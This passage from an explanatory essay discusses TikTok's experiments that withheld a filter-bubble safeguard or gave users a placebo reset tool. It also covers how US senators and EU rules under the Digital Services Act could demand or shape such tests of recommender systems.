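The group was also far bigger than it needed to be. According to Shopifreaks' *TikTok kept 10% of US users out of its 2021 filter bubble* (2026), TikTok's own reviewers described a trade-off between safety and measurement and recommended shrinking the group to below 1% of users. Even 1% would be about 1.5 million people. On the assumptions in the example above, 10,000 people would be enough to detect a fall in a theme's share from 20% to 19.6%. Much larger groups are useful mainly for measuring tiny changes in engagement or very rare harms.

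New York's attorney general has since also alleged that thousands of TikTok users who tried to reset their recommendations got a version of the tool that did nothing (Jones, 2026, *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges*). A placebo helps researchers separate the effect of the reset from the effect of pressing a button. But these users were trying to get away from what they were seeing, and the state says they included children.

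The comparison between the two groups in the 2021 test is probably the best evidence on whether spreading out similar videos works, but it doesn't appear to be public. If it showed a large drop in repetition, it would help TikTok answer the Commission and also make the decision to leave people without the safeguard look worse.

### Could regulators require such experiments?

Inspecting tests that a company has already run is the easier part. In a letter to TikTok, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal gave a good list of what to ask for (U.S. Senate, 2026). They wanted the size of each group, the number of minors by age, every metric, the full results, and a list of all American tests since 2019 that had withheld a protection. They also asked whether TikTok had ever dropped or changed a safety feature because of its effect on engagement.

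A company can decline to answer a letter from two senators. In the EU, the Commission could legally require answers to much the same questions, because Article 40 lets it make a very large platform explain how it tests its recommender systems.

Requiring new experiments is harder. Article 35 lists testing only as one possible way to reduce a risk. An ordinary holdout group could also break the law it was meant to evaluate. If every minor had a right to a feed that ignored viewing time, a company couldn't lawfully withhold that feed from some of them.

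A staggered launch would avoid this. If a law gave companies six months to comply, the regulator could have them switch users over in random order. Users still waiting would serve as the comparison group, and everyone would have the new feed by the deadline. But the comparison would cover only the first few months, and in the long tests at Facebook and YouTube, the early results later reversed.

The ethical problem is also much smaller when the new feature might be harmful, such as a ranking change meant to increase viewing, because the holdout group keeps the version that is probably safer.

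When a company tests a safeguard, a regulator could insist on small groups, short tests and an independent reviewer with the power to stop a test early. Excluding minors would spare them the risk of being in the group that fares worse, but nobody would then know whether the safeguard works for the people who need it most. The company would also have to name its measures in advance, or it could pick whichever result looked best.

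A full record of a company's tests could help show what its feed is built to maximise. Suppose that in the year before a law, a company tested 50 changes that improved users' survey answers but reduced time spent, and launched 5 of them. If it launched 30 out of 50 similar changes the following year, its priorities would seem to have shifted, regardless of its published weights. The company could make this comparison less informative by no longer testing changes that reduce time spent, so the number of such tests would matter too. The regulator would need to see the changes the company rejected, which neither code nor test accounts can reveal.
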